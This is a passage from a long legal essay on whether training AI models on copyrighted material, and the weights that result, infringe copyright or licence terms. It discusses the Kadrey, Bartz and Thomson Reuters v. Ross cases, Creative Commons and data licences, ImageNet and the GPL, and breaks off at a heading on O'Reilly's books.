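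Music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic over song lyrics may test the dilution theory more directly. Complete Music Update (2026) reported in April that the publishers had argued dilution in their request for judgment without a trial. At a hearing in October 2026, Judge Eumi Lee seemed open to Anthropic's defence and said that AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing, she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. No ruling appears to have followed by early December. Law360's *IP Notebook* describes the dilution theory as "unsettled".

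Some critics want courts to drop the market dilution theory altogether. The R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026), by Wayne Brough, argues that competition is not infringement. That is certainly true of the competing books, but Chhabria raised the question of whether it also settles the legality of the copying that made them possible. No appeals court seems to have answered that question yet.

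### Memory, and a reader with perfect recall

The Copyright Office's remark about imperfect impressions is true of most people and, to some extent, of models. In *Kadrey*, Meta's expert used prompts designed to make Llama repeat its training data and could not get more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs' expert reached 50 in 60% of tests with the version most prone to repetition. But Meta had trained its models not to output memorised text, so Llama's weights may have contained more of the books than these tests revealed. The tests also covered only thirteen authors' books, and a model might remember a more widely quoted book much better.

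Copyright law does not require readers to forget what they read. Suppose a chemistry tutor has perfect recall. She bought the textbook as a student, read it once and can recite all 600 pages, but she explains everything to her pupils in her own words. The publisher has no more claim on her than on a tutor with an ordinary memory.

American law defines copies as material objects in which a work is fixed and from which someone can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the help of a machine. A reader's memory of a book doesn't count as a copy, because the law treats her as a person and not as an object containing a book, and nobody else can get the text out of her head unless she chooses to recite it. A lawyer might still argue that her brain is a material object and that her memory is stable enough to be fixed, but treating that memory as a copy would have absurd results. Courts could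 order its destruction, as they can with other infringing copies, and reading carefully would become a legal risk.

The tutor's position changes when she types out chapter four. She has reproduced the work, even if she typed it from memory, because anyone who opens the file can read the chapter. In 1976 an American court found that George Harrison had infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine" when he wrote "My Sweet Lord", even though it accepted that he had copied the tune subconsciously. Fair use might excuse the tutor if she typed a page for her own revision, but it would be unlikely to excuse her selling the chapter to pupils. She could also infringe by reciting the chapter to a paying audience, though probably not by reciting it to one pupil at a kitchen table, because copyright restricts only public performances.

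A model shares features with both the tutor's memory and her typed chapter. Like her memory, its weights result from learning from many sources, and nobody can read the textbook by looking at the numbers in the file. A company that keeps the weights private and filters the outputs resembles a tutor who knows the book by heart but refuses to recite it. Alsup relied on a similar point in *Bartz*.

But the reasons for leaving the tutor's memory alone do not apply to model weights. A model is a file that its owner can duplicate, sell or publish, and a court could order its deletion without harming a person. If the weights of an open-weight model contain chapter four, anyone who downloads them may be able to extract the chapter, even if the developer doesn't want them to. For any passage that can be recovered, the model is more like the typed chapter than the tutor's memory. For everything else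 the model learned from the book, the comparison with her memory still holds, and the publisher needs some other objection, such as the copying during training or the large number of competing textbooks.

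## Using knowledge from a work and repackaging the work

The tutor with perfect recall is allowed to teach everything in her chemistry textbook, but not to type out a chapter and sell it. Courts distinguished what a book teaches from how its author worded it long before AI training, and the leading American case concerned bookkeeping.

### Ledgers and telephone numbers

Charles Selden wrote a book explaining a new way of keeping accounts. It included ruled forms that showed a business's accounts for a whole day, week or month on one page or two facing pages. A man named Baker then sold account books that worked in much the same way, with the columns and headings arranged differently. Selden's widow sued, and in *Baker v. Selden* (1879) the US Supreme Court ruled for Baker. Selden's copyright covered his explanation of the system, but anyone could use the system itself, which only a patent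 could have protected.

The Court compared the book to a treatise on medicines, whose author gets no exclusive right to make the medicines. It reasoned that people publish practical books to "communicate to the world the useful knowledge" in them, and that this purpose would be defeated if using the knowledge counted as pirating the book.

A less famous qualification allows the public to copy the author's diagrams or forms too if nobody can use the system without them, but only to put the system into practice, not to publish them in another book explaining it. On that reasoning, a company whose model balances chemical equations by the textbook's method is in Baker's position, while a company whose chatbot teaches the method is closer to a rival author, who may teach the same thing but must use her own words.

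Congress later put the rule into section 102(b) of the Copyright Act, which Open Casebook's *What is Protected?* reprints. Under that section, copyright never extends to any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", however the work describes it.

In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court applied similar thinking to facts. Rural, a Kansas telephone company, refused to license its directory to Feist, which published a directory for a wider area. Feist used the listings anyway, including four fake entries that Rural had planted. The Court ruled for Feist, holding that nobody authors a fact, however much work it takes to collect, and that copyright requires at least a "creative spark", which an alphabetical list of subscribers lacks. A compiler can own creative choices about what to include and how to arrange it, but rivals may still take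 the facts.

Feist copied more than a thousand listings from Rural's telephone directory without infringing its copyright, because the listings were facts. A literal reconstruction test would miss this distinction. A model that can recite the textbook's table of boiling points reproduces the data but perhaps none of the publisher's expression. To track copyright, the test must check whether the recovered text is expression, as well as whether it matches the original.

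### Four uses of one textbook

Suppose a customer asks the company's chemistry model to solve a problem using the textbook's method, summarize chapter four, write a course that uses the book's selection and order of examples, and reproduce two pages of the book word for word.

Anyone may produce the worked answer, because a method of balancing equations is a procedure under section 102(b), even if the textbook's author invented it and no other book contains it. The two pages are the author's expression, so the company would need a licence or an exception such as fair use to reproduce them. Fair use might cover a short quotation in a review.

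The summary is harder to judge. It uses new words and most of what it keeps is fact, but copyright extends beyond exact wording, since otherwise a pirate could escape by changing every tenth word. The Copyright Act's definition of a derivative work includes abridgements and condensations. In 1930 the American judge Learned Hand pointed out that one can describe any work at increasing levels of generality until only unprotected ideas remain. "Nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can," he wrote. A paragraph on what chapter four says about acids is surely safe, but ten pages that follow the chapter point by point, with the same comparisons and jokes, may not be.

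A summary of a novel is more likely to infringe copyright than a summary of a chemistry textbook, because copyright can protect a novel's detailed plot and distinctive characters as well as its wording. In 2025 a federal court in New York declined to dismiss authors' claims that some ChatGPT outputs, including a summary of *A Game of Thrones*, were substantially similar to their novels. Lemley and Cooper cite that decision among a growing number of disputes over model outputs.

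The borrowed course is hard to judge because copyright may cover only part of the textbook's selection and arrangement. Under *Feist*, an author can own a creative selection and arrangement of examples, even if someone else rewrites every example. But much of a chemistry textbook's order follows from the subject (atoms come before molecules) or from custom. An order chosen because it teaches well may also count as a method, which copyright doesn't protect. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the yoga teacher Bikram Choudhury had no copyright in his sequence of 26 poses and two breathing exercises, because the sequence was a system for improving health. The textbook's publisher would have the strongest claim if the author had made unusual choices, such as teaching all of organic chemistry through the contents of a kitchen.

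A reconstruction test that looks for near-verbatim text would catch the two reprinted pages but miss the close paraphrase and the borrowed course, either of which might infringe. So a company could pass the test and still have repackaged some of the book.

### Non-expressive use

Baker used Selden's system without having to copy Selden's book, whereas a company that trains a model copies every word. Matthew Sag, the law professor who largely agreed with the Justice Department about training, addresses this difference with a theory he set out in a 2009 article, *Copyright and Copy-Reliant Technology*. He calls such copying non-expressive use.

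Sag starts from the premise that copyright protects the communication of an author's original expression to the public. When a machine copies works only to compute something about them, no reader receives that expression, so Sag thinks the copying does not interfere with the interest copyright protects and courts should generally allow it. Courts have approved several such uses. In 2009, for example, an appeals court allowed a plagiarism-detection service to store students' essays and compare new ones with them. A similarity score does not show its reader any of the student's writing. The same reasoning would let a researcher scan a thousand chemistry textbooks to count how often they mention ethanol.

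A language model is a harder case because it learns from the expression itself, as Chhabria and Brauneis both pointed out. In its 2025 report, the Copyright Office called the way authors choose and arrange words "the essence of linguistic expression".

Sag can reply that learning how people write is different from communicating what one of them wrote. If the chemistry model explains acids in words that don't resemble the textbook's, no reader has received the textbook's expression. The reply seems right on this point. The objection shows that "non-expressive" is a poor name for a process that depends so heavily on expression, but not that training communicates anyone's expression to the public.

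But the reply depends on the model's output, and Sag accepts that memorisation weakens it. His 2023 article *Copyright Safety for Generative AI* also describes what he calls the Snoopy problem. A model trained on many pictures of Snoopy can learn the character well enough to draw him in a new scene, even if it cannot reproduce any of those pictures. Copyright protects distinctive characters, so the new drawing may infringe. A test that compares outputs with individual training images would not detect this.

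Sag's theory and the reconstruction test can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the weights contain chapter four almost verbatim, but the company keeps the weights private and filters the text out of every output. Sag's theory still favours the company because no reader receives the chapter, but the model is repackaged data under the reconstruction test.

### Is a model a derivative work of its training data?

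Some rightsholders have tried to avoid the question of what a model retains by arguing that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data, simply because its developer made it from that data. The argument has some appeal, because the statutory definition covers any form in which a work may be "recast, transformed, or adapted," and training does transform text. If it succeeded, the textbook publisher could claim rights over the chemistry model without showing that the model had kept a single sentence.

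In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, three artists argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion and every picture it produced were derivative works of the images in its training data. But they had conceded that its pictures were unlikely to closely match any particular training image. Judge William Orrick dismissed the claim in October 2023 and let them try again. In August 2024, he allowed a revised complaint to proceed. It alleged that the model contained the artists' works, which is a claim about what the weights hold as well as how the developer made them.

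Chhabria was blunter in an early order in *Kadrey*, in November 2023. The plaintiffs argued that Meta's LLaMA models were themselves infringing derivative works because they could not function without the expression taken from the plaintiffs' books. He called this "nonsensical", since nobody could understand the models as a recasting or adaptation of any of the books. To support their further claim that every output was a derivative work, he said, the plaintiffs would have to show that the outputs incorporated some portion of the books. A few months later, Judge Martínez-Olguín dismissed a similar claim about all of ChatGPT's outputs in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*.

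These claims lacked substantial similarity, the usual test for infringement when someone has not copied a work exactly. If training alone were enough, a model's limerick about cats would infringe the copyright in the chemistry textbook and every other book in its training data. The details of the test vary between courts. As Lemley and Cooper explain, the federal appeals court that covers California compares the two works objectively and then considers how an ordinary person would respond to them.

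The rulings fit the textbook analogy well, because a chemist's lab reports are not adaptations of the book she studied as a student. But the rulings leave open whether weights from which someone can extract chapter four contain a copy of chapter four. Lemley and Cooper think American courts have yet to confront that question, which they distinguish from the claim that a model is derivative by definition. (Lemley has represented the defendants in *Andersen*, *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, though he had no clients as of July 2026.) Nobody can judge whether weights are similar to a textbook by reading the two side by side, so a publisher that wants to show what the weights contain will probably have to get the model to output the text. A licence can, as a matter of contract, define "adaptation" more broadly than the statute does.

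### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering an IBM competition. They wanted lawyers to be able to ask a legal question in plain language and get the relevant passages from court opinions. Ross had about ten million opinions, which nobody owns, but it needed examples to teach its software which passages answered which questions.

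Editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service, write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in an opinion. Each headnote links to the passage it summarises. According to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*, Thomson Reuters argued that it had refused Ross a licence and that Ross then got the material through another company.

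That company was LegalEase Solutions. According to Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions. The writers labelled each passage great, good, topical or irrelevant. They used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions because the headnotes were "an easy way" to frame them. The passages labelled great were most often those Westlaw had linked to the same headnotes. Ross converted the memos into a machine-readable format and trained its software on them.

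Ross therefore took both the wording of the headnotes and the editors' judgement about which passage supports which point of law. Thomson Reuters could claim the wording more easily than the judgement. If Ross had written its own questions and borrowed only the pairings, its copying would have looked more like borrowing the textbook's selection of examples, and Thomson Reuters might have had a harder time.

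Ross was open about its plans to compete with Westlaw. It ran advertisements comparing itself with Westlaw, and its executives hoped that customers would use it as a substitute. Some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross shut down its platform the next year, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

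#### The 2,243 headnotes

Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge, at first declined to decide fair use without a trial. He changed his mind in February 2025 in *Thomson Reuters Enter. Ctr. GmbH v. Ross Intel. Inc.* (Bibas, 2025), admitting that wisdom "does not always find me", and granted Thomson Reuters most of what it asked for on direct infringement.

Ross's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes whose wording closely resembled the matching memo questions but differed significantly from the underlying opinions. Bibas compared each headnote with its memo question and opinion, and concluded that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 of them. According to the law firm FKKS, he felt able to judge substantial similarity himself because, as a lawyer and judge, he was an ordinary user of headnotes.

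On appeal, Ross argued that the headnotes were too close to the opinions to qualify for copyright. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, disagreed on 29 September 2026. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's explanation that editors had to choose which legal issue to cover and how much of the facts and reasoning to include. Those choices showed the minimal creative spark that *Feist* requires.

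Authors Alliance thinks the court was wrong about merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The concern is reasonable, because Westlaw tells its editors to keep headnotes under 800 characters where possible and generally to follow the court's language, which leaves little room for originality. But Judge Bibas chose the 2,243 headnotes partly because they differed from the opinions, so the editors had evidently found other ways to make the same points. The appeals court did not decide whether a headnote that copies an opinion word for word would qualify for copyright protection.

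#### Why it was not fair use

Ross's best argument was that it never showed the headnotes to its users. Montgomery-Reeves accepted that training on them was "arguably" a slightly different use from displaying them. But Westlaw used headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build a product that did the same. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentator's detailed account of the opinion, she called this "minimally transformative, at best".

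She then distinguished the cases that AI companies often cite. Google Books gave people a search tool that could lead them to buy the books it had scanned, whereas Ross wanted to replace Westlaw. In *Sega* and similar software cases, the copying was necessary to reach functional parts of a program that copyright does not protect. Ross could have written its questions from the ten million opinions it already had. It used the headnotes because that was quicker, and she wrote that ease, unlike necessity, "is not a justification for copying."

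The nature of the headnotes slightly favoured Ross, because they were published and largely factual, but the amount used counted against it. Ross pointed out that it had used only a tiny fraction of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court treated each headnote as a complete work and held that Ross had taken more than it needed. Market harm also counted against Ross, because it was building a substitute in Westlaw's market. Ross's conduct did not help its case either. Brinsa reports that Ross had tried to use a law-firm investor's credentials to get into Westlaw after learning that this broke Westlaw's terms.

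The distinction between ease and necessity could matter to Lemley and Casey's theory of fair learning, which relies partly on *Sega* but depends mainly on why a developer copied a work. The Third Circuit also asked whether the developer could have learned the same things without copying. However, Ross might have lost even under Lemley and Casey's theory, because it makes an exception for uses that interfere with a work's core market.

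Necessity is less clear for a language model. The chemistry company could get boiling points from a free table, but would find it harder to get millions of pages of clear modern prose that nobody owns. A developer might reasonably say that, for at least some kinds of writing, it had no equivalent of Ross's ten million free opinions. A publisher could answer that it was willing to sell a licence.

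The court did not decide how its reasoning applies to chatbots. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's software was "not a generative AI", since it only returned passages from existing opinions, and she called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Bibas had made a similar reservation in 2025. Lawyers still expect parties in generative AI cases to test the reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

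Ross asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on 2 December 2026, and Ross's lawyers say they will ask the Supreme Court to take the case (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*).

### Liability without reconstruction

Ross's liability did not depend on whether anyone could rebuild a headnote from its model. Montgomery-Reeves explains in a footnote that Bibas found the copying by comparing the headnotes with the opinions and the memo questions, which were training data. The comparison did not involve the model's weights or outputs. The outputs were passages that Thomson Reuters did not own, and Ross made this central to its appeal, asking whether fair use protects training for a search engine that "produced only non-infringing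 outputs", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. Ross lost anyway, and presumably would have lost even if the model had retained none of the headnotes' wording.

*Bartz* reached the opposite result. Judge Alsup found that the training was fair use, even though he assumed the models had memorised the authors' books. Both courts asked why the company had copied the material and whether its product replaced the original.

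Even publishing a whole work can sometimes be fair use. The company UpCodes put technical standards online in full after governments made them part of the law. In April 2026, the Third Circuit upheld a finding that this was probably fair use, largely because it gave the public access to the law (Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*). Ross's lawyer cited the decision at the start of his argument two months later (Third Circuit transcript, 2026). But UpCodes published rules that people were legally bound to follow, while Ross used a competitor's summaries to build a rival service.

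The reconstruction test therefore cannot determine whether training was lawful. It might still help answer the narrower question of whether the finished model contains the material, which could matter if a rightholder wants to stop a company from selling the model or sharing its weights. The court in *Ross* did not need to answer that question.

The textbook analogy fits the case better than one might expect. If a firm copied Westlaw's headnotes onto 25,000 flashcards, trained its staff with them and opened a competing research service, Thomson Reuters would have no claim on what the staff had learned, but it could sue the firm over the flashcards.

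## What a licence on training material controls

Ross had no licence from Thomson Reuters, so the courts did not have to decide what a licence would have covered. Rightholders who grant a licence usually attach conditions, and people disagree about whether those conditions also apply to a model trained on the licensed material.

Suppose the publisher of the chemistry textbook puts it online for free under a licence from Creative Commons, a nonprofit that writes standard copyright licences for people who want to share their work. The publisher picks the version called BY-NC-SA. BY means that users must credit the author, NC that they may use the book only for non-commercial purposes, and SA ("share-alike") that anyone who shares an adaptation must put it under the same licence. The company downloads the book, trains its chemistry model on it and sells access to the model. Whether it has broken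 the licence depends on four questions, in this order:

1. Does the training need the copyright owner's permission at all?
2. If so, does the licence give it?
3. Are the finished weights a copy or an adaptation of the book, so that the conditions apply to them too?
4. Are the model's outputs?

Whether anyone can reconstruct the book from the weights matters only to questions 3 and 4, because questions 1 and 2 are about copies the company makes before there is a model to test.

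### A Creative Commons textbook in a commercial model

A Creative Commons licence matters only where the law would otherwise require permission. If fair use or the EU's mining exception covers the training, the company can disregard the NC condition, just as it could disregard "all rights reserved" in an ordinary book. *CC License Guidance* recommends the most flexible licence that suits the author's goals, because a stricter one may limit what people do with the work without stopping AI companies. Creative Commons reviewed its advice in September 2026 and kept it largely unchanged. The result can look unfair, because a tutor who prints a textbook under an NC licence and sells copies to her pupils breaks the condition, while a company that trains a model on the same book and sells millions of people access to the model may not.

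In the EU, a company needs a licence to train on a publisher's material if the publisher has reserved its rights against commercial text and data mining. *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning* (Szkalej and Senftleben, 2024), a University of Amsterdam study, concludes that without such a reservation, the EU's text and data mining exception could cover all the copying done in training, and share-alike would have no effect at that stage.

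OpenStax, which publishes free textbooks under Creative Commons licences, prints a notice that its books "may not be used in the training of large language models" without its permission. In the EU, this notice might count as a reservation of rights if software can read it. In the United States, the notice cannot take away fair use from a company that never agreed to it. It is hard to reconcile with the most permissive of these licences, which already lets anyone copy the book for any purpose.

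Suppose a court decides that the company did need permission. According to Creative Commons, the attribution and share-alike conditions apply only when someone publicly shares the work or an adaptation of it, but the NC condition applies to every use that requires permission. The company copied the book to build a commercial product, so the licence doesn't cover its copies. The company has then infringed copyright, much as Ross did, even if the weights retain nothing of the book.

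The law blog TechnoLlama, which uses the same BY-NC-SA licence, has argued that training is compatible with it. The blog's reasoning is that a developer who trains on its posts extracts statistics from them without sharing or adapting them, so the licence's conditions don't apply. That seems right for attribution and share-alike, but the argument fails for the NC condition, because the licence allows even private copying only for non-commercial purposes. A commercial developer would have to rely on the blog's other argument, that a copyright exception covers the copying.

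The weights matter more if the company never copied the book. Suppose a university laboratory trains a chemistry model for research and posts the weights online, and the company downloads them and builds a product. The laboratory's copying was probably non-commercial. If the weights hold only general knowledge of chemistry, the company has copied nothing that belongs to the publisher, and the NC condition does not affect it. But if someone can extract chapter four from the weights, and the law treats such weights as a copy, the company copied chapter four for profit when it downloaded them.

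Szkalej and Senftleben reach a similar conclusion about share-alike. The licence defines adapted material as something derived from the original and changed "in a manner requiring permission". They take this to mean that protected features of the original must still be "shimmering through". They think a trained model is unlikely to meet that definition, and that a model without protected traces is no longer linked to the licence. Creative Commons adds that the only way to find out whether a model has memorised a work is to look for outputs substantially similar to it.

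If the weights do contain chapter four, a developer who posts them for anyone to download is sharing them, and would have to credit the author and use the same licence. A developer who keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access hasn't shared them, so neither condition applies to the weights. Share-alike is meant to keep knowledge open, but here it would apply only to developers who release their weights.

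A developer might also be unable to comply with both licences. Wikipedia's licence, BY-SA, lets people use its articles and adaptations of them commercially. If a model contained passages from both Wikipedia and the textbook, and each licence covered the whole file, the developer would have to both allow and forbid commercial use of the model. In practice, the developer would have to remove one of the texts or not release the model.

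Whether the licence's conditions apply to an output depends on what the model writes. The licence places no conditions on an explanation of acids in new words. But Szkalej and Senftleben read the EU's text and data mining exceptions as not extending to outputs, so the company would need permission to supply two pages of the book commercially, even if an exception had covered the training. A customer who then posted the pages online would have to credit the author.

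Creative Commons also advises developers who would rather follow the licences than test whether the law requires them to. It recommends that they link to the source of the dataset, release models trained on share-alike works under the same licence, keep every stage non-commercial if the data includes works under non-commercial (NC) licences, and leave out works whose licences forbid adaptations. It warns that this advice is likely to go further than copyright or the licences require.

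Licence conditions carry over most reliably when the material is published in a dataset. If the company cleans up the textbook, adds it to a collection of chemistry texts and publishes the collection, it is sharing the book itself, so the share-alike condition applies. The EU exceptions are of little help because they allow copying for text and data mining but not republication, as one contributor to an Open Source Initiative forum explained. Szkalej and Senftleben also see a risk that, if the publisher dropped the share-alike condition, a developer who trains on the collection may not have the lawful access that the EU exceptions require.

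### Licences written for data

Some licences deal with analysis and models more directly. The Linux Foundation wrote several versions of the Community Data License Agreement. One of them, *Community Data License Agreement Sharing 1.0*, listed in SPDX's catalogue of standard licences, requires anyone who republishes the data to keep it under the same agreement. It imposes no obligations on "Results", meaning whatever someone obtains by analysing the data with a computer, but Results may not include "more than a de minimis portion of the Data", that is, more than a trivial amount.

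This is close to a reconstruction test in a licence, but it measures retention against the data as a whole. Suppose the dataset contains 10,000 textbooks and the model can recite one of them in full. The model has retained 0.01% of the data, which may well be de minimis, but 100% of one author's book. Copyright law would measure the copying against the individual book. A licensor who wants to protect each work would have to set the limit per work.

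The Linux Foundation dropped the limit from the permissive version it released in 2021. SPDX's *Community Data License Agreement Permissive 2.0* defines Results as "any outcome obtained by computational analysis", expressly including machine learning models, and places no restrictions on them. On its wording, even a model that had memorised the entire dataset would count. The licensor loses little, because the only condition for sharing the data itself is to include the text of the agreement. However, the data provider does not promise that the data is free of other people's rights. If a provider had included the chemistry textbook without permission, the publisher could still sue a developer who copied it.

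The Open Database License, which OpenStreetMap uses for its map data, distinguishes databases from things people make with them. *ODC Open Database License v1.0* defines a Derivative Database as an alteration of the database or a substantial part of it, and a Produced Work as a work "such as an image, audiovisual material, text, or sounds" that results from using the database. Share-alike applies to the Derivative Database. Someone who prints a map may license it as they please, but the OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Licence/Licence and Legal FAQ* explains that anyone who receives the map can ask for the database behind it, including any changes.

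Model weights don't fit the licence's definition of a Produced Work or of a database well. They are not on the list of typical Produced Works, but they also lack the methodically arranged, "individually accessible" contents that the definition of a database requires. If a model counted as a Produced Work, its developer could keep the weights closed but might have to share the improved map data with the public under the share-alike terms.

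OpenStreetMap has had to draw this line for Garmin map files, which are databases internally but which people normally distribute as maps to look at. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Open Data License/Produced Work* treats such a file as a Produced Work unless someone distributes it for another reason or extracts the data to use as a database. The test therefore depends on what people do with the file, not only on whether they could extract the data. Under that test, a company could defend a model that happened to memorise some addresses, but not one it had built to supply them.

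The OpenStreetMap Foundation's lawyers and volunteers have also used a test closer to reconstruction. MobilityData, a nonprofit that publishes public transport data, asked whether using OpenStreetMap to define locations triggered the share-alike requirement. The answer, recorded in the foundation's *Licensing Working Group/Minutes/2025-12-08* (2025), was that it did not, partly because MobilityData does not release location data in a form "that could be used to reconstruct" the licensed data. The case did not involve AI, but it shows that people who administer a data licence find a reconstruction test usable.

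*Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (Benjamin, Gagnon et al., 2019) proposed the Montreal Data License because existing licences did not distinguish between kinds of use. The paper lists separate rights that a licensor can grant or withhold. The right to benchmark lets a developer train a model on the data to see how well it performs, but not reuse the weights for anything else. The right to commercialise outputs lets the developer sell what the model produces, but not the model itself. The right to publish lets the developer share the model, but only for research or further publication. To supply the model to customers, the developer needs the right to commercialise the model.

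None of these rights depends on what the weights retain. If the textbook's publisher granted only the output right, the company could run a paid chatbot but could not release its weights, even if they contained no sentences from the book. Benjamin and colleagues do define a "Representation" of data in a way that resembles the reconstruction test. A Representation must not contain individual data points or let anyone infer them "with currently existing technology". This is stricter than a de minimis limit because it does not allow even one data point. A file that qualified in 2019 might also no longer qualify after someone invents a better way to extract data.

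### ImageNet

Developers have faced an unresolved version of this problem for years. ImageNet contains more than 14 million labelled images, which researchers at Princeton and Stanford gathered largely from the web. Anyone who downloads it from them agrees to use it only for non-commercial research and education. But researchers, including some at large companies, trained image classifiers on it and posted the weights, often under licences that allow commercial use. Companies then built many commercial products on those weights.

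The argument for applying the non-commercial condition to the weights is that they would not exist without the images, and that anyone could otherwise avoid the condition by getting a researcher to do the training. Companies that use the weights can reply that they never downloaded ImageNet or agreed to its terms. ImageNet's creators also don't own the copyright in most of the photographs, so the agreement is nearly all they can enforce. A photographer might have a copyright claim, but it would not be based on ImageNet's terms.

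If the test is whether training photographs can be reconstructed from the weights, the companies have a fairly good defence for image classifiers. A classifier takes a photograph and outputs probabilities for labels such as "tabby cat", so it has no ordinary way to output a photograph. ResNet-50, a popular classifier, takes up about 100 megabytes, and its usual training set has about 1.28 million photographs. That is roughly 80 bytes per photograph, so the weights cannot hold the whole collection, though they might still retain something of a few photographs.

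It is also unclear which uses count as non-commercial. Benjamin and colleagues ask whether fundamental research is commercial if the researcher works for a company, and whether a university's use becomes commercial if its technology office later sells the results. They also thought it highly uncertain that weights would count as a derivative work under a share-alike licence. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, comes with a warning that its pre-trained models may carry terms derived from their training data and that users must work out whether they have permission. No court seems to have settled the matter.

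### Does a model that can output GPL code carry the GPL?

The GNU General Public License (GPL) is the best-known share-alike, or "copyleft", licence for software. Anyone may use and change a GPL program, but whoever distributes a program based on it must put the whole program under the GPL and provide the source code. Models that write software have almost certainly trained on a lot of GPL code. Some programmers argue that if a model can output recognisable GPL code, its weights must contain that code. They conclude that the model is a work based on the code, so anyone who distributes it must do so under the GPL.

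Programmers disagree about whether a model's weights contain its training material. In a discussion on LWN, a news site for Linux developers, pbonzini (2025), in *How to check copyright?*, argued that weights are a "lossy representation" of the material but still contain it, because a language model can be used to compress some texts so well that it must already hold large parts of them. A lossy representation can still be a copy, like a blurred photocopy that people can read, although another programmer thought it contradictory to say that something lossy can reproduce the original. The important reply is that a model retains some programs and not others, so the argument has to be made program by program.

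A third participant objected that some prompt will produce any given text, even if the prompt is only an instruction to repeat that text. Anyone who wants to show that GPL code is in the weights must therefore show that the code did not come from the prompt. The participant also noted that most texts are hard to recover even with very specific prompts.

The GPL's own definition limits the second step. Under version 3, a work is based on an earlier one if someone made it by copying or adapting all or part of the earlier work "in a fashion requiring copyright permission", which resembles the Creative Commons definition of adapted material. A model that can output only a few lines of the earlier work does not meet this definition if those lines are too short or functional for copyright to protect, as lines that open a file or sort a list often are. The argument is much stronger if the model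 can output a substantial program.

Even then, the model would not become GPL software automatically. A developer who distributes a GPL program on other terms does so without permission and infringes copyright. A court could award damages or order the developer to stop, but it would not normally change the model's licence. The developer could choose to comply with the GPL or retrain the model without the code.

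Complying would also require deciding what counts as a model's source code. The GPL defines source code as the preferred form for making changes. In the Open Source Initiative forum, a long-standing contributor to the Linux distribution Debian argued that programmers have debated the meaning of "preferred form" since at least 2003 without agreeing, and that weights are a plausible candidate alongside training data. Another participant said they could not afford to retrain even a fairly small model and would want the weights. A developer of an open-weight model already provides the source if the weights qualify, but if the training data is the source, the developer would have to publish works that it may have no right to publish.

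A developer in the same thread complained that several models had been trained on code the developer had released under the AGPL, a stricter relative of the GPL. Unlike the GPL, the AGPL requires anyone who runs a modified version as an online service to offer users the source, even if they never distribute the program. But this condition also applies only if the model is a version of the program, which depends on what the weights contain.

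Programmers who sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022 over the coding assistant Copilot based their case largely on its outputs, alleging that it reproduced open-source code without the notices that the code's licences require. A claim about outputs is easier to prove than one about the model's weights, because a court can compare the suggested code with the original.

### What a contract can add

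A publisher can use a contract to get more control than copyright gives it. An AI company that signs an agreement not to train on a textbook, or to delete its model after two years, must keep that promise even if fair use would have allowed the training. Szkalej and Senftleben suggest that Creative Commons could use this method. Licensors in the EU would opt out of commercial text and data mining, then permit training on the condition that the developer releases the model on share-alike terms. This condition would apply whether or not the weights contained any protected text.

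A promise not to release a model's weights binds only the people who make it. If the company released the weights anyway, the publisher could sue the company but would generally have no contract with the thousands of people who downloaded them. To take action against them, the publisher would need each recipient to agree to the same terms, or it would have to rely on copyright, and that claim would depend on what the weights contain.

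American courts have sometimes let contracts protect material that copyright does not. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), Matthew Zeidenberg bought a database of telephone listings on disc under a licence that allowed only non-commercial use, then resold the listings online. Under *Feist*, copyright did not protect the listings. The appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence anyway, reasoning that a contract affects only its parties while copyright affects everyone.

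Other courts have been less willing. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright, and courts disagree about when a contract claim is equivalent. In 2024 Judge Alsup, who later decided *Bartz*, dismissed claims by the social network X that the company Bright Data had broken its terms by copying and selling public posts. He thought X was trying to set up a private copyright system over posts that belonged to its users. A textbook publisher would be in a better position than X, since it usually owns or controls the copyright in its books. A contract claim also requires agreement. A signed licence is good evidence of that, but a link to terms of use at the bottom of a web page may not be.

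In the EU, Article 7 of the 2019 copyright directive makes contract terms unenforceable if they conflict with the exception for scientific research, but it does not protect commercial mining in this way. A university could therefore ignore a clause against mining in a journal subscription, while the chemistry company probably could not. British law similarly protects mining for non-commercial research. Singapore does not let contracts exclude its exception for computational data analysis, even when the analysis is commercial. A clause against mining in a textbook licence could therefore bind the company in Germany but have no effect in Singapore.

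### O'Reilly's books

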